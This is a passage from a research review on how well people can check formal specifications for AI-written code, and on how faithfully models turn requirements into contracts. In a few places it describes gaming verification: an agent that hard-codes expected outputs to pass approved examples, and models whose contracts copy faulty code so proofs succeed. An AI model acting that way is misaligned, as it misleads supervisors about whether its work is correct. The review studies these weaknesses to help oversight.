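Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, most of them without training in formal methods, on 30 cases each. Participants chose from three answers: valid, invalid because no route obeys the formula, and invalid because some route that obeys it loses. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Random guessing would score 33%, and always answering "valid" would score about 50% because half of the formulas were valid. Most answers were right for valid formulas but wrong for formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

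The presentation made no significant difference to accuracy. For a given case, some participants saw the raw formula, some an indented version in English and some a decision tree. They tended to prefer the English version.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether working through examples helps people judge specifications. Their 55 participants saw formulas with the operators written as words and answered only "valid" or "invalid". One group judged the formulas without drawing routes. A second group had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the formula before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but the software rejected any route that broke the formula.

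Overall accuracy was 65%. The three groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, which did not differ significantly, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. These averages exclude eight people who gave up, so they probably overstate how well the method works. The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments does not show progress, because the second offered two answers instead of three, and guessing between two scores 50% on average.

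The drawings help explain why the exercise failed. When a formula was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid had usually drawn routes that did obey it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it, but three winning routes don't rule out losing ones. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught. A supervisor could similarly ask what the worst program is that would still pass a coding agent's specification. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than laypeople or logicians.

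The tendency to answer "valid" is more likely to carry over to code than the percentages are, because Kaufman and colleagues found a similar tendency with Python code. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their percentages to real systems. The logical task is the same for code, since a person still has to consider everything a specification permits. But a game formula consists mostly of coordinates and time limits, whereas a postcondition for a program can use familiar names and operations. Hurley and colleagues also deliberately made their formulas harder than necessary by writing every condition in terms of absolute positions, because a phrase such as "distance from the opponent is always more than 2" would have made the task trivial. Good specifications use such phrases, though the reader then has to trust the definition of "distance".

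In all of these experiments, researchers have to fix the intent in advance, as a description of a function or the rules of a game, so that they can score the answers, whereas a supervisor judges a specification against their own wishes. The supervisor may know these wishes better than any description, or may not have thought them through.

### Misreadings of temporal logic and Z

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied which mistakes people make with temporal logic. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to temporal logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students from a logic course and researchers who had used the notation before to translate formulas into English and English into formulas:

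| Participants | Errors when reading a formula | Errors when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Participants made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, which favours having an agent draft the formula and a person read it. But the reading task was to paraphrase a formula, and someone can do that correctly without noticing that the formula differs from what they wanted.

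When people wrote formulas, they most often left out an "always". For example, the rule that every request eventually gets an answer is `[](requested => <>answered)`. Without the `[]`, which means "always", the formula covers only a request made at the first moment, so a server that ignored every later request would pass. When people read formulas, they often misunderstood "until". In this logic, "the door stays locked until the alarm stops" also requires the alarm to stop at some point. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven later ones missed that requirement at least once. Greenman and colleagues report that their findings are leading to changes in Alloy, and they renamed one confusing operator in their own course.

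Similar research on Z, an older specification notation based on sets and logic, goes back to the 1990s. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, set out to test whether people make the same errors with formal notation as psychologists had documented for logical statements in ordinary language. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, found that people's reasoning about Z depends on features that should not matter to the logic, such as negative wording and whether the formula is about something familiar. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, when a formula referred to real things, people reasoned from what they knew about those things instead of from the formula. A supervisor who already knows how payroll is supposed to work could easily do the same when reading a payroll specification.

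Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested students in a class on specification and verification. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. But recognising symbols is the easiest part of understanding a specification, and these students were studying the subject at the time.

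### How much training helps

Training in formal methods helps, but only to a limited extent. The researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study made roughly 40% fewer errors than the students, but got more than a quarter of the formulas they wrote wrong. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about formal methods scored higher, with a modest rank correlation of 0.28. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity, but only seven of their participants rated themselves above the middle of the scale, so the study was unlikely to detect one. Vinter found that years of experience best predicted accuracy with Z. Short courses taught people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly.

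Confidence was a poor guide to correctness in Siu and colleagues' experiment. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. The others were slightly less sure of their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. It is still sensible to ask a trained colleague to check a specification, but a colleague who feels sure should have to show a case where the specification fails, as the reviewer of the Lean problems did for each error.

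### Business users and AI-written analyses

Most participants in these experiments could program or had some technical training. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people in marketing and sales with no professional programming or data science experience. An AI model wrote and ran code to analyse a company's sales data, and the participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results. The study used no formal specification, so it is only indirect evidence on this question, but it does show how well people judge software in their own field without having to read any notation.

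In a first survey, ten people judged eight analyses by an AI. A note with each analysis warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, participants missed serious flaws and caught none consistently. In one task, half of them noticed that the AI had tried only $1,000 when the user had asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200. In another, most missed that the AI had explained peaks in sales without considering holidays, although marketing people know about holidays.

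Participants noticed errors in the account more often than omissions, which suggests that people may also have trouble spotting a missing clause in a specification.

In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the accounts into separate steps. Eight of nine people then noticed the problem with the price range. Only four of nine noticed it when each step also came with two alternatives, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. On some other tasks, people found more flaws when they saw alternatives. The samples are small, and because every analysis contained at least one flaw, the study cannot show how often people would reject a sound one. Several participants asked for charts and concrete figures instead of descriptions of methods.

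### Ratings are a poor substitute for accuracy

Some studies measure only how good a specification seems to people. In *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 graduate students, all trained in a contract notation for the C language, rated specifications for 14 functions without knowing who or what had written them. Specifications by human experts averaged 3.95 out of 5 for how well they captured what the functions were meant to do. Those from the two best AI tools averaged 4.07 and 3.92, which is not a significant difference.

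A mechanical comparison on a larger set of 50 programs did find a difference. With GPT-5, the two tools' specifications covered 76% and 60% of what was in the experts' specifications. The 14 rated functions may have been easier than the rest, since Ma and colleagues chose only functions that every tool could handle. Still, the students could have given a 4 to a specification that was missing something important. They did recognize very bad specifications. They gave the weakest tool an average of 1.6, and its specifications covered only 16% of what was in the experts'.

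Ratings can also be a misleading guide to how specifications should be presented. The participants who preferred formulas in English, for example, judged them no more accurately. Before claiming that people can review specifications, a toolmaker should plant errors in some of them and count how many of those errors people find.

### No experiment compares all four formalisms

As of December 2026, a search found no experiment that compares contracts, property-based tests, refinement types and lightweight formal methods on one task. The existing accuracy figures come from different people, tasks and answer options. For example, the figures for Python postconditions (74% and 49%) are higher than the one for temporal logic (45%), but they do not show that postconditions are easier to judge. None of the experiments above asked people to judge a generator or a refinement type.

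The closest studies vary something other than the formalism. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students wrote missing Dafny contracts and loop invariants with and without an AI tool. They succeeded more often and worked faster with the tool, but they used only Dafny. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which some developers had to write down their requirements before generating code with ChatGPT. This greatly affected how often the code passed hidden tests, but the experiment varied how explicit the requirements were, not their notation.

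A proper comparison could use the shared-elements function. Researchers would write the same specification in each formalism, remove the same clause from half of the copies, and give each participant one copy to judge. For Alloy or TLA+, they would also have to decide whether participants see the model, the counterexamples or both.

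## Experiments on asking people about examples or plain-language statements

A person who cannot judge a postcondition may still know that the shared elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should be [2]. Some tools therefore hide the formal notation and ask the user about concrete outputs, or let the user write in plain language. Experiments on these tools are encouraging but small, and hardly any measure whether people become better at judging specifications.

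### How TiCoder chooses its questions

TiCoder is a research tool from Microsoft that looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user about them. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a function in plain language.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output, which may be wrong.
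3. The tool runs every program on every test.
4. It picks the test that splits the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
5. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". The last answer is for inputs that the function does not have to handle, such as −4 for a square root.
6. After a "yes", the tool drops every program that gives a different output. After a "no", it drops every program that gives the proposed output. After "undefined", it drops nothing.
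7. The tool returns to step 4 until it runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions. It then shows the remaining programs together with the tests the user approved.

In step 4, each test divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail. The test's score is the number of programs in the smaller group divided by the number in the larger, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the programs agree.

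Lahiri illustrates the dialogue with the shared-elements function. The user accepts [2,3] as the answer for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and rejects [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. Suppose there are four candidate programs, and a third test about order:

| Candidate program | [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] give [2,3] | [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2] | [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] give [2,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats, sorted | passes | fails | passes |
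| No repeats, in the first list's order | passes | fails | fails |
| Counts copies, in the first list's order | passes | passes | fails |
| Keeps every entry of the first list that is also in the second | passes | passes | fails |
| Score | 0/4 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

The first question is about [2,2]. The user says no, which removes the last two programs. One of the remaining two passes the test about order and the other fails it, so that test now scores 1 and comes next. A "yes" leaves only the sorted program. The test with [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] would not have eliminated any programs here, though it would remove a program that always returns an empty list.

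At best, each yes-or-no answer halves the number of candidate programs, so seven questions could narrow 100 programs down to one. But some questions don't eliminate any. For a function that computes the ratio of zeros to other numbers in a list, the top-scoring test used an empty list. Eight programs passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so it was 8/11, or 0.73. But the ratio does not exist for an empty list, so the right answer is "undefined", which eliminates no programs.

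### Fifteen programmers choose among five programs

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested this method on 15 people in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Most were PhD students and the rest worked at Microsoft, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three small Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task had five programs, four faulty ones written by an AI model and a correct one taken from the problem set. Participants could read and run the code, and had to find the correct program or say that there was none.

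One assistant showed all five programs. Another first asked two yes-or-no questions about outputs and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third asked participants to type the right output for two inputs and removed programs in the same way.

| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | Typed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Self-reported cognitive load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
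| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (p = 0.001), while the rise to 64% is not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced cognitive load. The differences in time could be due to chance.

With 15 people using each assistant once, 40% and 84% are about six and thirteen correct evaluations. Having fewer programs to choose from explains part of the gain, but probably not much. A random pick would be right 20% of the time with five programs, and 25% to 33% of the time with the three or four left after correct answers. A more serious concern is that the researchers chose tests they knew would catch one or two of the faulty programs, and a tool might not find such tests for a new problem.

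The mistakes show why typing an output is harder than approving one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 approved it, but half of those who had to type the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. On another task both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who got the yes-or-no version rejected them. That is better than in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, where programmers approved 51% of incorrect postconditions, but two wrong outputs are very little evidence.

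A wrong answer in TiCoder removes every correct program, so the user has to choose from faulty programs or notice that none is right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can skip a question.

### The same method with perfect answers

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder without human participants, on two sets of Python problems. They used a hidden correct program to answer every question, so the results are an upper limit on what real users could achieve. The language model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for each problem, and the researchers measured how often the program TiCoder ranked first was correct.

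They report an average gain of 45.7 percentage points after up to five questions answered with typed outputs. However, their individual results for seven models on both sets of problems average only 33.5 points, or 26 points with yes-or-no answers. The stronger models gained less because they made fewer mistakes to begin with. GPT-4-32k, for example, went from 61% to 79% on HumanEval with five yes-or-no questions.

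Typed outputs did better than yes-or-no answers in the simulation because they carry more information than a "no". In the human experiment, people who typed outputs did worse than those who answered yes or no, although that experiment was too small to be conclusive. A designer who relied only on the simulation would probably choose the wrong kind of question.

The simulation also suggests that running the tests works better than showing them to the model. When GPT-4-32k got all the available tests in its prompt, its first program was correct for 70% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 76% after a single yes-or-no question. A model can still write a program that fails a test in its prompt, whereas step 6 removes any program that fails an approved test. TiCoder can't repair programs, though, so more questions would not have helped with the 11% of HumanEval problems for which none of the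 100 candidates was correct.

### People who cannot program

The best evidence on non-programmers comes from a study of database queries. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 non-programmers to determine which query matched each of 240 questions in English. For each question, participants saw a tiny database and up to six possible results, and picked the right result without seeing any queries.

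One question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query finds the first names of cat owners and of dog owners and returns the names on both lists. The query looks reasonable, and even an expert could miss the error. But if the database contains an Alice Jones with a dog and an Alice Smith with a cat, the query returns Alice, and anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

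To find such databases, the tool generated large random ones, kept those on which the likely queries' results differed most, and then deleted records to shrink them. In a simulation, the databases for one question contained ten records in total, while the original sample databases averaged more than 33,000. Nobody could work out the right result by hand from 33,000 records, so shrinking the input matters as much as choosing it well.

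The tool also treats wrong answers more gently than TiCoder. It assigns each query a probability and updates it after every answer:

> new probability of a query ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the query is correct

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose query A starts at 60% and query B at 40%, and people pick the right one of two results 90% of the time. If someone picks B's result, A gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing by their sum puts B at 86%. If that pick was a mistake and the next answer favours A, the probabilities return to 60% and 40%. TiCoder would have dropped A after the first answer.

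The language model's first choice was correct for 59% of the questions. With the non-programmers' answers, this rose to 75%, the same accuracy as the database experts who had originally written the queries. However, the 75% combines answers from several people, so one person supervising alone would probably do worse. Two of the researchers had also used the same tool to decide which queries were correct, which may have favoured the tool. In a separate simulation by Zhong and colleagues, perfect answers raised accuracy from 72% to 91%.

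Database queries also suit this method unusually well because their output is a short table that a layperson can check against the question. The woman running the healthcare platform could have judged such a table, but she could not have learned from any table whether her backups were usable.

### Writing app properties in plain language

People can also write the specification in plain language and let a model turn it into code. Xiong, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps*. In their format, a property for a file manager reads roughly like this:

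```text
Before:  a list of items and the search button are on the screen
Steps:   pick an item whose name contains no "."
         click it
Check:   the path now contains the item's name
```

The property is meant to express that clicking a folder opens it. The translated version runs as a property-based test, in which a tool generates random taps and swipes.

Ten graduate students in software engineering, all with at least four years of programming experience, took part after a tutorial and a practice exercise. Each wrote three properties in plain language and three others directly in Python, which made 60 tasks. They watched short videos of the behaviour they had to describe.

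| | Plain language, then translation | Python by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per property | 273 s | 626 s |
| Correct properties | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The time saving is large, but the difference in correctness could easily be due to chance. The one failure in the plain-language group came from a participant who wrote "click" instead of "long click". Most errors in the Python group came from unfamiliarity with the testing framework. The comparison probably overstates how much time a developer would save today, since the researchers switched off code completion and the people writing Python had no AI help.

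The researchers also did not ask participants whether the translated properties matched what they meant, which is the step that matters most for supervision. Participants wrote the descriptions, and the researchers translated them and checked the results. A translation can be wrong even when the description is right.

Plain language does not prevent mistakes in the specification either. The file manager property uses "contains no dot" as a stand-in for "is a folder". A file called README has no dot, so the test could click it, fail to find its name in the path and report a fault in a correct app. Someone who cannot program has a fair chance of noticing this in the English version if they think of such a file, but little chance in the Python version.

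### Dafny students with AI help

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* reports an experiment on a different kind of help, in which an AI tool writes the formal notation and the person stays in the editor. The seven students had six weeks of experience with Dafny. Each got six programs without contracts or loop invariants, with up to 15 minutes for each. They did three with the tool and three by hand, and the two groups swapped tasks so that each program was done both ways.

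They succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks with the tool, compared with 42.1% by hand, and took 6.2 minutes on average instead of 11.1. The paper does not give the total number of tasks. 85.7% equals 18 of 21, but 42.1% doesn't match any whole number out of 21. It does match 8 of 19, so two manual tasks may be missing from the count.

A larger experiment in the same master's course had similar results. Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, gave 14 students one Dafny problem with ChatGPT and one without. The average grade was 17.4 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.4 without. Each problem had one part with a ready-made contract and one part where students had to write the contract from a plain-language description. ChatGPT raised the average by 9.6 points on the first part and by 6.4 on the second, so it helped less when students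 had to formalize the intent themselves. Carreira and colleagues also cite an experiment with the B-method, another formal notation, in which access to ChatGPT did not make students' specifications more correct.

Both Dafny experiments measure whether a person with an AI tool can produce a contract that passes. In the seven-student experiment, the supplied programs included test cases, and Dafny checked the contract against them. A weak contract would usually fail those tests, so the students did not have to spot the weakness themselves. A supervisor who has only an idea of what the program should do would first need someone to write the tests.

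### Counterexamples and translations back into plain language

A tool could use TiCoder's method on specifications instead of programs. For example, the two Dafny contracts for shared elements differ in that one uses "implies" and the other uses "if and only if". Given the inputs [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], the first accepts an empty list as the result and the second rejects it. The tool could ask whether an empty list would be acceptable, and a user who answered "no" would rule out the weaker contract without reading a formula. Lahiri and colleagues expected their method to extend to postconditions, and Fakhoury and colleagues named property-based tests and contracts as future work. A search in December 2026 found no experiment that had tried this with people.

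The search also found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured whether people judge specifications better after seeing counterexamples, generated inputs or a translation back into plain language. Among the nearest studies, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) has GPT-5 write test cases for Alloy models, because writing a varied set by hand is laborious and error-prone. It evaluates the test cases but not how well people judge specifications with them. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants made 120 assessments of plain-language specifications that AI models had derived from food-safety regulations. They rated the specifications highly for completeness and clarity, even though their comments revealed omitted clauses and invented details. Like the ratings in the previous section, these do not show how many errors the participants missed.

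Older work on showing people what code does is more encouraging. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) summarises two such studies. In 2023, Liu and colleagues translated generated spreadsheet code back into predictable plain-language phrases, which helped users see what the code would do. In 2024, Ferdowsi and colleagues displayed a program's values as it ran, which made AI-written code easier to validate. But the spreadsheet users could see the results directly, and the participants in the second study could read code.

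Sato also collected 18 public accounts of people working with AI systems, mostly to build software, and several of these people could not code. Models usually followed a correction when it stated a condition that someone could check. Understanding the models' output was a separate problem. One woman with no programming experience rebuilt her app three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. These are self-reports by people who chose to publish them, so they can't show how common the problem is.

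When a model translates a formula back into plain language, it can leave out the same clause that the formula gets wrong. Examples don't have this weakness, because their outputs come from running the program and the model can't alter them. Plain-language comments also did not make reviewers more accurate in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. A sensible tool would probably show both, with the sentence to explain the rule and an example to test it.

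### What a few examples leave undecided

Each answer settles only the behavior the user was asked about. The two answers in Lahiri's dialogue establish that the result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should not be [2,2], but they don't determine the order of the result. The program that sorts and the program that keeps the first list's order both remain candidates, and so would a program that fails only on negative numbers. The approved examples are a very incomplete specification, and an agent that later edits the code could satisfy them by storing the expected outputs in a table.

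The questions also depend on how the candidate programs differ. If every candidate ignores repeats, no test will distinguish them on that point, and the tool will never ask about it. This becomes more likely as models get more consistent, because a single misreading can then appear in every candidate. Random inputs from a separate generator, as in the database tool, can cover cases that the model's own tests miss, but they do not help when all the candidates agree.

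Yes-or-no questions work poorly when the user would accept more than one output. Someone who does not care about order would approve both [2,3] and [3,2] for the same input. TiCoder would drop the programs that return [3,2] after the first "yes" and all the others after the second. The Dafny tests from the seven-student experiment handle this better. When searching for 3 in [3,2,1,3], positions 0 and 3 are both acceptable. One test checks whether the contract guarantees "0 or 3" and should pass. Another checks whether it guarantees 0 and should fail. If the second test passes, the contract is stricter than the user wanted.

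Larger programs make all of this harder. Lahiri notes that sampling many candidate programs becomes expensive for large blocks of code or tasks that span several functions. Some outputs are also too hard for a person to judge, and Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of the 100th prime number. A requirement like "the account never pays out more than it holds" must hold for every possible order of events, so a user who approves three sequences hasn't specified what should happen in the others.

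Apart from the 11 people in the database study, every participant in these experiments could program or was studying a technical subject. The samples ranged from 7 to 15 people, and the researchers always supplied the intent. The results justify asking supervisors about concrete outputs, but nobody has measured how well non-programmers can use such questions to supervise an agent working on their own software.

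## How faithfully AI models turn plain language into specifications

A non-expert who supervises a coding agent will rarely write the formal specification. Even the tools that ask people about examples start from programs that a model wrote. If the model drops a requirement while translating a request, the checker won't enforce it. The supervisor may not notice the omission, since programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment approved half of the incorrect postconditions. This kind of supervision therefore depends heavily on accurate translation.

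### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers can check a generated specification against tests, altered programs or confirmed bugs, or have an expert compare it with a trusted specification. Expert comparison is the most direct method but is slow, while the others miss any mistake that their cases do not trigger.

*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) describes a postcondition that a model wrote for a function meant to return the largest prime factor of n, where n is above 1 and not prime. The postcondition requires that the result divide n and that no number from 2 up to the result's square root divide the result. The correct program passed on every test, but the postcondition doesn't require the result to be the largest prime factor. It also allows a result of 1, because there are then no numbers to try, so a program that always returns 1 would satisfy it. The model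 left out the precondition on n, so when a verifier searched all inputs for a failure, it tried n = 1 and reported a bug in the correct program.

### Python and Java

Richter and Wehrheim measured how common such mistakes are on 164 HumanEval problems. They asked three models for postconditions alone and then for full contracts. For each contract, CrossHair, a tool that searches for failing inputs, had 60 seconds to find one on which the correct program broke the contract, or one that the contract allowed but the problem excluded. With GPT-5, the results were:

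| | Postcondition only | Full contract |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the correct program on all tests | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| CrossHair finds no failing input | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| Also catches every faulty program, using known failing inputs | 7.3% | 39.5% |

Most of the drop from 86.6% to 13.0% came from missing preconditions, which the first prompt had not asked for. A supervisor can avoid much of this problem by asking for a full contract. The problem in the last row is harder to fix. About 42% of GPT-5's full contracts passed CrossHair's soundness check but let at least one faulty program through.

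Handwritten tests can also make models look better than they are. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested 24 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 40 HumanEval problems adapted so that models could not rely on memorised answers. The handwritten tests covered every branch of each program, but they accepted 32 postconditions from Claude 3.7 that automatically generated tests then showed were wrong (9.6% of those accepted).

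None of the 24 models solved all 40 problems, and all of them failed the one about finding the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. The best attempts passed 93% of the tests but wrongly counted "11" as a repeated letter. Prasetya and colleagues acknowledge that a human programmer might make the same mistake.

Older results were weaker. According to Prasetya and colleagues, Endres and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat in 2024 and got no correct postcondition for about 39% of the HumanEval programs. That year, He and colleagues got sound postconditions 99% of the time from models with only about seven billion parameters. But they asked only for partial conditions, such as that the result is not empty, so the high score is weak evidence that those conditions would catch a wrong program.

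Translating a single statement is easier than writing a whole contract. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) tested models on 96 tasks, each of which was to translate one English sentence about a Java method. Claude Opus 4.8's first answer was equivalent to the reference 90.6% of the time, and GPT-5.5's was 88.5% of the time.

One sentence stated that if an element is inserted into a list at a valid index, it is at that index afterwards. One candidate translation treated an index as valid only if it was below the length of the list, which excludes insertion at the end, where the index equals the length. Another candidate got the range right but crashed if the inserted element was `null`, Java's marker for a missing value.

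Liu and colleagues' tool chooses between candidate translations much as TiCoder chooses between programs. It picks the most plausible translation that the code satisfies and the most plausible one that the code violates, finds a case on which they differ, and asks the user about that case. In the experiment, a program with access to the right answer answered in place of the user, so the results do not show how well people would answer.

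### Dafny and Lean

The best results come from Dafny. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, which also reports the experiment with seven students, describes a test on 110 programs. The researchers removed each program's contracts, loop invariants and proof hints. Models then had to restore them so that Dafny could verify both the program and its test cases, and they received Dafny's error messages after each failed attempt:

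| Model | Verified on the first attempt | Verified within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together | 47.3% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 17.3% | 34.5% |

The researchers also compared the contracts with the experts' by hand and found that 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. The proofs caused most of the difficulty. According to a statistical model of these results in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, each additional proof hint in the expert's solution cuts the odds of success by about 44%, compared with 5% for each additional line of annotation. This helps supervisors, because they have to read the contract but not the hints.

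However, the models received test cases and a correct program along with the description, which is more than most supervisors could give them. All four contracts that differed from the experts' matched the program more closely than they matched the description. Three allowed inputs that the description excluded, such as an empty list, because the program happened to handle them.

Models do worse in Lean when they have to write a specification without seeing a program. *AuXSpec* tests this on its 300 reviewed problems, counting a specification as successful if it compiles, passes the tests and satisfies several AI judges. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 57.7% of the problems at the first attempt and 81.3% with four attempts, compared with 29.8% and 59.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also trained a much smaller open model for this task, with no reward for hard-coded test answers. Training raised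 its first-attempt success rate from 4.5% to 65.7%, higher than any general-purpose model they tried.

The researchers reviewed 100 of the accepted specifications by hand and still found errors in ten, all in the preconditions, which define the valid inputs. Preconditions also caused most of the problems in Richter and Wehrheim's experiment, so a supervisor who can ask only one question about a draft should probably ask which inputs it excludes.

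On Verina, a separate set of 189 Lean problems, including test cases in the prompt raised the first-attempt score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 42.1% to 85.1% and that of Claude Opus 5 from 77.8% to 86.2%. Some of this gain may come from the models fitting their answers to the tests used for scoring. Still, a supervisor who cannot read Lean can often supply a few example inputs with the right outputs, and this seems to be one of the most useful things they can do.

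The scores for different languages do not show which formalism is easiest to translate into, because the test conditions differed. The Dafny models were given a correct program and up to ten attempts, while the first-attempt Lean scores come from models that were given no program.

### When the program beside the requirement is wrong

An agent often writes a specification while looking at its own code, which may be faulty. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models write specifications when shown correct or incorrect code. They used 500 programming-contest problems with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs, all originally written by people. For each program, three models received the requirement and the code, without being told whether the code was correct, and wrote a contract in ACSL, a contract notation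 for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the contract. If the program is incorrect, the proof should fail when the contract is faithful to the requirement.

One of their problems shows how a program can influence a contract. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the shape so far, so the number of cells goes 1, 5, 13, 25 and so on. A correct program computes the number for order n as 2n(n − 1) + 1.

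- When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it wrote that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved this immediately, because the contract and the program contain the same formula.
- When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it wrote that order 1 has one cell and that order n has 4(n − 1) more cells than order n − 1. This follows the description closely, but the proof failed. Showing that the two definitions always agree takes an argument by induction, which Frama-C's solvers could not find on their own.

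So the contract that ignored the requirement was easier to prove. The program in Wang and colleagues' example is correct, but suppose it instead returned 4(n − 1) + 1, which counts only the centre and the outermost ring. This is right for orders 1 and 2 but gives 9 instead of 13 for order 3. The faulty program would rightly fail verification against the contract based on the requirement, but a contract copied from the program would be just as easy to prove as before, and the supervisor would see a wrong answer successfully verified.

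For the 903 faulty programs, the contracts turned out as follows:

| What the model wrote | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the requirement, so the proof fails | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| Misstates the requirement, and the proof fails anyway | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Follows the faulty code, so the proof succeeds | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Too weak to expose the fault, so the proof succeeds | 1% | 4% | 4% |
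| Proof fails, but the contract could not be classified | 34% | 9% | 13% |
| Not valid ACSL | 19% | 46% | 43% |

The models seldom copied the fault outright, but they clearly followed the requirement only about a quarter of the time. When a faulty program passed, the contract had followed the faulty code in 60% of cases (111 of 185) and was too weak in the rest. These labels are rough because software assigned them by running each contract on up to 40 test cases. In a sample of 150 contracts, people judged that 41 followed the requirement, while the software found only 29, so a quarter is probably an underestimate. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have lowered the scores.

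A successful proof is still useful evidence. GPT-5.5's contracts led to a successful proof for 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the faulty ones. If half of an agent's programs were wrong, about 13% of those that passed would be wrong. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figure would be 39%. The supervisor learns very little from a failed proof, because about 56% of the programs that failed with GPT-5.5's contracts would be wrong, hardly more than the assumed half.

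Letting the models revise their contracts in response to Frama-C's messages raised the average share of contracts that followed the requirement from 25% to 29% for faulty programs. But GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that further revisions can bring a contract closer to what the faulty code does. This is plausible, since describing the program's actual behaviour is often the easiest way to make a proof succeed.

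They also compared the contracts with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model works through the program step by step in plain language and judges whether it is correct. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs) was 91%. The reported figure for GPT-5.5's contracts is 26%, but it counts the rejection of a faulty program only if the contract was also classified as faithful. If every correct verdict counts, the figure is about 61%. Someone who only wants a good guess about whether a program works would currently do better to ask the model directly.

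Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of Java assertions. They changed 66 statements to make them false of the code, then asked two open models to translate them. GPT-oss translated 55% correctly on the first attempt, down from 85% on the main set of true statements. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 75% to 17%. The models seem biased toward statements that fit the code, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to show where the code departs from the request.

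### Property-based tests written by agents

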